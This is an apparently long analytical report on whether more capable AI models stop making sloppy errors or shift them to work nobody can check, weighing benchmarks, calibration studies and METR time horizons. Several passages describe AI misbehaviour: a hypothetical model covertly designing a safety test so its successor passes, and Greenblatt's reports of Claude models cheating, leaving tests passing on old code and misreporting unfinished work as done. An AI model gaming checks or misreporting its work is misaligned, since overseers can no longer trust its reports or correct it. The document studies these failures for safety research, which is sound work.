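# Do more capable AI models stop making sloppy errors, or make them where no one can check?

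## The two views and the terms they depend on

With each generation, AI models make fewer mistakes on any given task. AI safety researchers disagree about what this means for the dangers of more powerful systems. Some expect careless errors to fade, leaving systems that competently pursue the wrong goals as the main worry. Others expect people to give better models harder work, including work nobody can properly check, so mistakes will keep getting through however good the models become. The disagreement matters most where developers use AI for safety research, because a mistake there can lead a company to release a dangerous system.

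Suppose an AI company is about to train its strongest model yet. Its safety team worries that the new model might behave well during testing and badly afterwards, so it asks the company's best current model to design a test for this. A day later, the model delivers a method, working code and a write-up. The test detects all four of the small models that the team has deliberately trained to misbehave in secret. The researchers rerun the code and get the same numbers. A second copy of the model reviews the work and finds two small slips, which the first copy fixes. The company adopts the test, and releases the new model after it passes. But the test worked on the small models only because planting the bad behaviour had left a trace in them, and bad behaviour that arises in ordinary training leaves no such trace. Nobody at the company can discover this flaw, because they have no model known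 to have learned bad behaviour in ordinary training on which to try the test.

The case is invented, though parts of it already happen. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents develop methods to reduce ten alignment failures, which are ways a model departs from what its developers intend. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure all ten failures, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Designing the test in the invented case is research of that kind.

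### Wentworth's slop story

The dispute in its present form goes back to January 2025, when the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), argued that the typical path to an AI catastrophe runs through "slop, not scheming". He starts from a deliberately simplified picture with two kinds of AI. Early transformative AI has roughly human ability and can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence is far more capable than people, and Wentworth expects it to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves some hard technical problems. Many people hope that early transformative AI will solve those problems. His story tells how that hope fails:

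1. A lab builds an early transformative AI and notices that it can dramatically speed up research, including research on alignment.
2. The lab's alignment team puts the system to work on the problem of aligning superintelligence.
3. The system produces slop, which looks fine at first glance.
4. The team cannot test the proposal, because the real test is to build a superintelligence and a failed test could be fatal. All the team's experience is with weaker systems, so its judgement is a poor substitute.
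5. The team concludes that it has solved the problem. The lab applies the supposed solution and turns up the AI's self-improvement.
6. By the time anybody notices the mistake, if anybody does, it is too late.

In several variants, the obvious remedies fail. If the team members ask the AI to attack its own proposal, they may get reassuring arguments with fatal gaps, since arguments that satisfy them are much easier to find than a real solution. Someone may probe the AI and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, but the proposal will still be wrong. In other variants, the lab is at fault: its leaders never ask for a solution or want only the appearance of safety, or the organisation distorts a good answer while implementing it. These problems would remain even with a flawless model, so they add to the danger but do not bear on whether capability removes error. Adding more generations of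 AI between the first and the last does not help much, because each generation has to get the next to do its share of the problem properly.

Wentworth thinks a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully is between 2% and 20%, and he places most of the total risk elsewhere. He does not derive a figure for the risk from slop. His story shows that a catastrophe can happen without scheming. Whether that is the typical kind of catastrophe depends on whether steps 3 and 4 still hold for systems much better than those of early 2025.

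One reader asked Wentworth whether an AI that solved old puzzles in physics or biology would show that it can produce more than slop. He answered that he expects the same systems to make checkable breakthroughs in other fields while producing slop in alignment. Training can reward success where success is easy to check, but where it is hard to check, an answer that plays to evaluators' predictable biases can outscore a better one. If he is right, however many theorems an AI proved, they would not settle whether its alignment work is slop.

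About two weeks later the alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), described something similar from his own work. When he asked models for new proofs, he got arguments that looked plausible but proved circular on close reading. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and the holes in the proofs of OpenAI's o1 took him even longer to find. This is one person's experience with models that have long since been surpassed, but it shows how a better model's remaining errors can take more work to catch.

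One reader took the opposing view in the comments on *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, objecting that an AI that produces slop is nearly the same thing as an AI that does not work very well. If its safety ideas merely sound good, the reader argued, its ideas for self-improvement should be no better, so it should never reach superintelligence. Demski replied that a lab can quickly test whether a change improves a model today and discard it if it doesn't, but the change's long-term effects are harder to check. A sloppy system could therefore help to build powerful AI while failing to make it safe. The reader was not persuaded, and held that superintelligence requires a correct understanding of arbitrary complex domains, so reaching it would mean getting rid of slop along the way.

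### What the terms mean

In everyday use, "slop" means AI-generated content that nobody requested and nobody reviewed, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines it. Wentworth uses the word for work that somebody requested and usually somebody reviewed. In this report, *sloppiness*, or slop, means work that looks adequate but is wrong, incomplete or careless, without any hidden long-term aim behind it. The faulty test is an example if the model merely overlooked the question of whether planted misbehaviour resembles natural misbehaviour.

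A sloppy system may well be able to do better. Another reader of Wentworth's essay supposed that an AI as good as a human alignment researcher would know when it was producing slop. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a strong language model might write excellent research in response to one prompt and poor research in response to another, because the second prompt leads it to predict what less competent people would write. Defining slop as lack of ability would make it disappear by definition as capability rises, while the definition above leaves open whether it does.

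*Scheming* means covertly and strategically pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend, which is close to how *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word. The model in the opening case would be scheming if it had found out about the trace and built the test around it so that its successor would pass. *Goal-directed failure* is broader and covers any harm from a system competently pursuing a wrong goal, openly or in secret. If an agent whose job is to keep a website online openly locks out engineers who want to take the site down for urgent repairs, that is a goal-directed failure but not scheming.

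These terms separate failures by their cause. A sloppy model and a scheming one could produce identical write-ups, which would be equally hard to review. But the remedy depends on the cause, so Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), treats evaluation failures and scheming as distinct barriers to handing this research over to AI. Real behaviour can also be hard to classify. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes models that oversell unfinished work but, in his judgement, have no coherent wrong goal.

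A *grader* is whatever scores a model's output during training. It can be a program that runs tests on code, a person who picks the better of two answers, or another model with a marking scheme. *Ground truth* is the correct answer or real outcome against which someone can judge the work, now or later. For a weather forecast, it is the next day's weather. For the faulty test, it is how the new model behaves after release, by which time the company has already made its decision. An *undetected error* is one that passes every check made before people rely on the work. An error found a month after release still counts, even if a company with better reviewers might have caught it earlier. So does a flaw that a schemer plants on purpose, if it passes those checks.

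### The two views as arguments

The people in this debate wrote essays and comments, and few of them would agree with every statement below. The premises are numbered so they can be tested one at a time.

The *error-elimination view*:

- **E1.** On any fixed task, a model's error rate falls as its capability rises.
- **E2.** The improvement carries over to the tasks people actually assign, including tasks whose results they cannot check.
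- **E3.** Developers have both the means and the incentive to remove the sloppiness that remains.
- **E4.** Wrong goals do not fade in the same way. A more capable system pursues a wrong goal more consistently and more effectively.
- **Conclusion.** Rising capability removes sloppiness and leaves goal-directed failure as the main remaining risk.

The *moving-frontier view*:

- **M1.** People give better models harder work, up to and beyond the capability frontier (the hardest tasks that a model completes with some stated reliability).
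- **M2.** The verification frontier (the hardest tasks on which the available checkers can reliably tell good work from bad) does not stay ahead of the work people assign.
- **M3.** Training reinforces whatever graders approve, so the errors that survive it are mostly the ones that graders miss.
- **M4.** AI reviewers do not close the gap, because they tend to miss the same errors as the models they review.
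- **M5.** In some important work, ground truth arrives too late for anyone to correct the mistake.
- **Conclusion.** Undetected error persists at every level of capability, and it can cause a catastrophe without any scheming.

Almost everyone accepts E1, but it proves little without E2. For the other view, M1 and M2 are enough to show that undetected errors will persist, as long as models still make some mistakes on the hardest work. If M3 and M4 also hold, the problem is worse and two remedies are ruled out. M5 is needed only to show that persistent errors lead to catastrophe, since a mistake that people find and repair in time is harmful but not catastrophic.

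Seth Herd's *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026) supports a premise on each side. In support of E3, Herd expects models to get better at monitoring their own reasoning and catching their mistakes, and thinks developers have a reason to work on this because it would get more out of any given model. He also warns that if models improve at complex reasoning without improving at spotting their mistakes, people will become more likely to accept slop that they cannot fully understand, which is the situation M2 describes.

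### Three error rates

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three quantities. *Errors per fixed task* is how often a model fails on tasks that stay the same across models, as in a benchmark. *Errors per assigned task* is how often it fails on the work people give it, which changes as models improve. *Undetected errors per assigned task* counts only the failures on that work that no check catches.

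The three measures of error are related by simple arithmetic. When the assigned work is sorted by difficulty, each level has a share of the assigned tasks, *w*, an error rate for the model, *e*, and a share of those errors that review misses, *m*. Errors per fixed task is *e* at that task's level, and E1 concerns only this measure. Errors per assigned task is the sum of *w* × *e* over all levels, and undetected errors per assigned task is the sum of *w* × *e* × *m*.

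The invented figures below compare an older and a newer model, each assigned 1,000 tasks. Reviewers catch every error in routine tasks but miss a fifth of the errors in moderate tasks and three fifths in hard ones.

| Kind of task | Older model: tasks | Error rate | Errors | Undetected | Newer model: tasks | Error rate | Errors | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 10% | 80 | 0 | 200 | 2% | 4 | 0 |
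| Moderate | 200 | 30% | 60 | 12 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 8 |
| Hard | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 400 | 20% | 80 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | | 140 | 12 | 1,000 | | 124 | 56 |

The newer model is at least three times as reliable on every kind of task, and its errors per thousand assigned tasks have fallen slightly, from 140 to 124. E1 holds throughout, but undetected errors have more than quadrupled, so both views can be partly right about the same model. The company would find the increase hard to notice from its own records, because it can count only the errors it catches, and those have fallen from 128 to 68.

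If the company had kept the newer model on the old mix of work, undetected errors would have dropped from 12 to 4. With the new mix, they would fall below the older model's 12 only if the model became capable enough to cut its error rate on hard tasks from 20% to under about 1.7%, or if checking improved enough that reviewers missed fewer than one in twenty of the errors in those tasks instead of three in five.

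This count treats all errors as equal, although one faulty safety test can matter more than a thousand faulty spreadsheets. It also leaves out what happened to the 400 hard tasks before the newer model did them. If people used to do them, they made undetected errors too, so the newer model may still be an improvement.

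## The case that capability removes errors

The view that capability removes errors draws support from large gains in test scores. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier. A few months later, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that model beating its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on every test. Scores rose from 44.8% to 73.4% for reading charts and from 27.6% to 64.9% for controlling a simulated robot.

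Results like these support premise E1, that error rates on a fixed task fall as capability rises. They leave E2 open because the answers on these benchmarks can all be scored, while E2 also covers work whose results nobody can check.

### One experiment, twelve models

Many researchers believe that models make little progress on work that is hard to check, because each new model they ask for a research idea or an experiment design gives them an unusable answer. In August 2026, one researcher tested whether this impression can be misleading by giving the same research task to 12 OpenAI models from the past three years.

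The task was to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei that proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. In the experiment, the judge is a small neural network that has to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing the pixels, and then the judge picks a winner. The debaters choose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which finds good moves in a game by exploring many possible continuations, and they are not trained. A correct program therefore needs a judge that can work from very few pixels and a debate game with a proper search.

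The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program, let each model try three times, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

| Model | What its attempts were like |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Starts on the digit classifier, then descends into nonsense |
| GPT-3.5 | Defines the classifier correctly, but fails to train it on a few pixels, lets the debaters play at random, or makes other conceptual mistakes |
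| GPT-4 | Gets neither the judge nor the debate game right |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Puts placeholder functions where the hardest parts should be |
| GPT-4o | Uses placeholders again, or gets the tree search wrong |
| o1 | Builds a genuine tree search and debate in one attempt; the other two have flaws |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Mostly correct, with subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Most attempts substantially reproduce the experiment, and all three of GPT-5.6's do |

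The number of requirements met rises from GPT-3.5 onwards, so progress was measurable three years before the pass-or-fail result changed. On a pass-or-fail measure, the ability seems to arrive all at once, because almost every attempt before GPT-5 fails.

The experiment also shows that a task can look uncheckable only because early attempts are so poor. To train a model on a task, developers need a score that separates better attempts from worse ones. In 2023 all the attempts were so far from correct that their scores would have differed little. Once models could write partly working programs, checking them against the same 14 requirements separated the better programs from the worse.

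Someone who calls alignment research uncheckable today may be making the same mistake. But the researcher could write this list because the experiment was eight years old and anyone could look up what a correct version contains. No such list exists for a new safety method. In the invented case of the faulty safety test, the missing requirement was that planted misbehaviour should resemble natural misbehaviour, and nobody at the company could have scored that requirement.

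The errors also became harder to see as the models improved. Anyone who opens GPT-4 Turbo's program can find the placeholders, but one error among the GPT-4.1 and o3 programs was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns. The minus sign reverses the score, because a move that helps the honest debater hurts the liar. Without it, the liar picks pixels that help its opponent. Such a program can run normally and make debate look like a better safety method than it is. For a time, the better models' mistakes were more dangerous, but later models mostly got the experiment right, as E1 predicts.

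### Paid freelance work

One task with three attempts per model is weak evidence about work in general. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare an AI agent's submission with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

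In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, completed 2.5% of the benchmark's freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Most failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted files in 17.6% of submissions and incomplete work in 35.7%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Many failures occurred because agents couldn't check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant inspecting a building design or playing a game.

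The rate has risen quickly since then. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's table gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which the company announced on November 9, 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Part of the rise to 15.8% came from better working conditions. The Center gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise drafts.

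The success rate is still only 41.3%, so nearly six in ten projects fall below the professional standard. Someone who thinks capability removes errors can fairly reply that the trend matters more than the level, and a rise from 2.5% in thirteen months gives little reason to expect progress to stop.

The index measures errors on a fixed set of projects, so it cannot show what clients will ask for once those projects are easy. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work whose results evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as search-engine optimisation. The two views differ most on this kind of work.

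### Would a capable model know?

Another argument for E2 is that a model as good as an expert should recognise bad work, including its own, even if no one checks it. The reader who put this to Wentworth imagined writing slop for a client who paid by the word and shredded the pages unread, and said the writer would still know it was slop. The reader added that an AI whose flawed arguments satisfy a team of researchers must be thinking about the researchers' psychology as well as about alignment.

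If that is right, a very capable model produces slop knowingly rather than carelessly, which looks more like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The argument thus leads to the error-elimination view's conclusion that the remaining failures are goal-directed.

Wentworth had already answered that a model might write well or badly depending on the prompt. He added that awareness does not help unless the model tries to prevent the failure. He saw nothing in training that would make it try, because he thought trying would not improve the model's predictions, earn it more reward or make its behaviour simpler to encode. That seems too strong for work with a good grader. If a program has to pass tests, a model that catches its own bugs earns more reward. His answer is more convincing for alignment proposals, where the grader may never notice the failure.

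A model may also detect a problem without reporting it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* describes signs of an internal signal that could let models judge whether they will answer a question correctly, though the ability is coarse and depends on context. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.) Language models also assign probabilities to the words they might write. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, recounts 2023 research in which these probabilities matched the models' accuracy better than the confidence they stated when asked. The column's author suspects that human feedback is partly responsible, because it has taught models that listeners like confident answers. Herd cites tests in which models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a confident final answer,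 so a user who read only the answer would not see the doubt.

### How well models predict their own failures

To measure this kind of self-knowledge, researchers ask a model how likely it is to succeed and compare its estimates with the results. A model is well *calibrated* if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex was 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the average estimate was 77% and 22% worked, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it was 61% and 27% worked.

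The reviewers could barely tell good solutions from bad. Given one of each, they would estimate a higher chance of success for the good one 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents that saw only the task and the existing code did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before any attempt, because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it could not look up. The reviewer found the patch's logic plausible and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

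*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that such overconfidence may arise because an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. Different instructions help somewhat. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, the share of faulty solutions that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for correct and faulty solutions by about the same amount. The other two models lowered theirs more for faulty solutions, though again the sample was too small to rule out chance.

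Newer models have since overtaken all three, so it matters more whether self-knowledge improves with capability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, compared models from three families on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would fail, except in Anthropic's Claude family.

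Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions made sense given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted contracts they should have declined. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures and accepted fewer contracts, and their profits rose, but even they remained overconfident.

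More recent evidence points to a modest advantage for stronger models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the frontier model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 percentage points, while the most overconfident small model overestimated its own by 38 to 41. Some advantage would appear even if stronger models were no better at predicting their own success. A model that always predicts 80% is overconfident by 50 points if it succeeds 30% of the time, but by only 10 points if it succeeds 70%. Harder tasks can likewise increase overconfidence by lowering success rates. On the harder of the two benchmarks in *Blind Spots*, every model lowered its predictions, but its success rate dropped further.

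Agents are still especially overconfident on long tasks. Halfway through, agents in *Last Step Matters* (2026) estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. By the end, their average estimate had dropped to 65%, still about twice the success rate.

### Proposals for better self-checking

Developers may be able to fix overconfidence, as E3 assumes. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski argues that current models tend to give a convincing answer over a correct one when the two conflict, and proposes making models more *coherent*. He wants a model to apply its understanding of ethics when it writes code, and to use what it knows in one context in another. It should also know the limits of its knowledge, and correct its mistakes instead of rationalising them, even if that means failing to reach the conclusion a user asked for. Demski thinks developers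 might borrow ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved. He calls all this conjectural and gives no worked-out training method.

Herd's proposal in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* is closer to current practice. People pause to double-check a step or look for the best case against a conclusion they like, often without noticing that they do it. Herd cites a study that compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more effort on managing their thinking, while the models had many of the same habits but often failed to use them unprompted. Another study he cites found that reasoning models tend to repeat an error when they review their own work, but that a modest amount of training on good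 critiques greatly improves their results on hard mathematics. This evidence suggests that developers can train models to check their own work, but that ordinary reasoning training does not reliably produce this skill.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a more direct method, which rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In text-based simulations, a small model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without lowering its success rate. It did not learn to predict which of its attempts at a given task would fail, and someone deciding whether to rely on a particular piece of work needs that prediction.

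The method also works only where developers find out whether the work was right, because otherwise they can't reward accurate confidence. A model might learn caution in programming and carry it over to alignment research. Herd expects many metacognitive skills to be general, though he notes that in one study the internal signals of correctness did not transfer very well between topics.

Suppose the caution did carry over, and an AI told its developers that it did not know how to align a superintelligence. Demski thinks this would be much better than convincing slop. The critic who debated him in the comments thought it would hardly matter, because the problem would remain unsolved and people would build superintelligence anyway. The warning would prevent a disaster only if someone acted on it, and Demski granted that if the leading labs do not care whether their own AI thinks it safe to proceed,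 sharing research that makes their models more capable is a bad idea.

### What customers pay for

Developers have a commercial reason to reduce slop, because unreliable work wastes their customers' time and money. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as a model that verifies its own work and flags results that don't reproduce. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5, reports that the model had a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is a cheaper line of models, so the comparison is not like for like, but the difference is large enough to suggest real progress. It also bears directly on the gap between knowing and reporting, at least for coding, where a tester can compare the summary with the code.

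But customers pay for the reliability they can observe. Demski watched a developer try a tool that builds a whole application from one prompt. The tool seemed like magic on the first simple examples, but the developer lost enthusiasm over the next few hours. Demski suspects that it worked best on the sort of example people try first. He expects better tools to keep impressing users for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, while the underlying fault remains.

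This can happen with a finished product, as in one Remote Labor Index project that required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A client would have to inspect the 3D file to catch the substitution.

The Center for AI Safety found a similar pattern when it built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. It adjusted the judge to accept about 3% of earlier models' work, roughly the share that people accepted. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted only 6.3% and 8.3%. A customer who relied on this judge would have received more acceptable work from the newer models, but also far more bad work that the judge had approved. For both models, people rejected most of the projects that the judge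 accepted.

A commenter on Herd's essay argued that human raters often reward slop in training, so better metacognition might reduce it a lot in coding but only slightly in conversation. Herd agreed that this could happen, but he expects AI to become most valuable as a replacement for human work, where customers need correct answers more than flattery. That is plausible for payroll software, because employees complain when their pay is wrong. A lab that uses AI for alignment research needs correct answers at least as badly, but it cannot reward a developer for supplying sound proposals if it cannot tell them from flawed ones.

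## Why better models are given harder tasks

A programmer who finds that a model can fix a function will soon ask it to write a module, and later a whole application. The moving-frontier view depends on this habit (premise M1). If people keep giving models work near the limit of their ability, the share of tasks that go wrong may not fall, no matter how much scores on fixed tests improve.

Usage records from Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing multi-step work to AI agents, show that users are assigning longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues measured the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. That share rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A single long task is enough for a user to be counted, so the figure does not measure what share of all assigned tasks are long.

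OpenAI's own researchers are also giving agents increasingly complex tasks, and the agents are succeeding at them more often, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Assigned work is clearly getting harder, but the argument also depends on how fast this is happening.

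### How much harder the work has to get

A small invented model shows what the argument needs. It places the AI's ability *c*, the checker's ability *k* and the task's difficulty *d* on one scale:

- chance that the AI fails = 1/(1 + e^(*c* − *d*))
- chance that the checker misses a failure = 1/(1 + e^(*k* − *d*))

An AI whose ability equals the difficulty of the task fails half the time, and each extra point of ability divides the odds of failure by about 2.7. The same rule gives the chance that the checker misses an error. Multiplying the two chances gives the share of tasks that end in an undetected error.

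| Situation | *c* | *k* | *d* | AI fails | Checker misses the failure | Undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Better AI, same work | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5% | 50% | 2% |
| Better AI, somewhat harder work | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 18% | 82% | 15% |
| Better AI, work at its limit | 7 | 4 | 7 | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| Better AI and better checker, work at the limit | 7 | 7 | 7 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

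The better AI produces more undetected errors than the old one only if difficulty rises above about 6.1, roughly 70% of the way from 4 to 7. If people raise difficulty less than that, undetected errors become rarer even though checking has not improved. So for undetected errors to become more common, difficulty has to follow capability closely while checking lags behind. It takes much less for them to persist, since slightly more than one task in seven still ends in an undetected error when *d* is 5.5.

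The model leaves out two things that have opposite effects. It gives each task a single difficulty, although some work is much easier to check than to do. It also assumes that a better AI's mistakes are as easy to spot as a worse one's on the same task, but Demski's experience with flawed proofs suggests they can be harder to spot.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how hard a task AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve, like the one in the invented model, to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time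 horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it fails half the time, so a model from 2020 and a model from 2026 have the same failure rate at their horizons. The newer model's longer horizon lets it attempt longer tasks, but a user who always assigns tasks at the horizon will see it fail just as often.

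But users can get more reliability by giving models shorter tasks. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's estimates of the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time (2 hours 17 minutes) and 80% of the time (25 minutes). A user therefore had to cut the task length by more than four fifths to reduce the failure rate from 50% to 20%. METR does not report a task length for 99% success, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

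A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks that a model reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks fell into which group could assign long work with few errors. The models' own predictions would be little help because they are so overconfident, so users would have to learn this from experience.

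Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

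The individual figures are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had run short of tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks in its suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It also found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

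Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes a person relates to its difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. People can sometimes assign a model much longer tasks without getting much closer to the limit of what it can do.

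In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to its limit on work that calls for judgement. The faulty safety test in the opening example was also a model's attempt to design an evaluation.

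### Success rates on real research

OpenAI's internal figures show whether harder assignments have used up the gains from better models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

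If a researcher had assigned tasks of two to four hours in March and tasks twice as long in October, the success rate would still have risen, from 23% to 35%. Keeping it at 23% would have required more than doubling the length of the tasks in seven months. This suggests that capability can grow faster than task difficulty, even when difficulty rises fairly steeply, which is evidence against the strongest form of the moving-frontier view.

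Even so, agents failed to finish most of these tasks alone, and success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimated a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs, while the failure rate for writing the code that runs finished models for users was 75%.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's benchmark. For the most capable models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon Naam derives from OpenAI's real research work, so his figure must be about 12 minutes. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score, and leave out the messiness of ordinary work. He concludes that popular forecasts of AI progress are too fast. If his estimate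 is right, it also means that researchers who give agents several hours of work are giving them far more than they can complete reliably, as M1 says.

The newest models also struggle with ordinary office work at a research organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

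### Greenblatt's observations

In an April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt described routinely pushing Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to their limits on large, difficult projects, often with several agents running unattended. He reported that they skipped parts of the work, claimed to have finished, played down problems and sometimes cheated. On some kinds of task, he said, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. This behavior was worst on big or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary software engineering, and where no program could easily check the result. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical coding to see much less of it.

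In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could run several operations at once and stop partway through them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said that it had not. He had found the problem only because he tried the program himself.

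Greenblatt also observed that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early when it had nearly filled its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Its window held 200,000 tokens, or word fragments. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens and tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. It could therefore finish many jobs that Opus 4.5 would have abandoned, but a milder form of the same problem returned on longer ones. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to the larger window.

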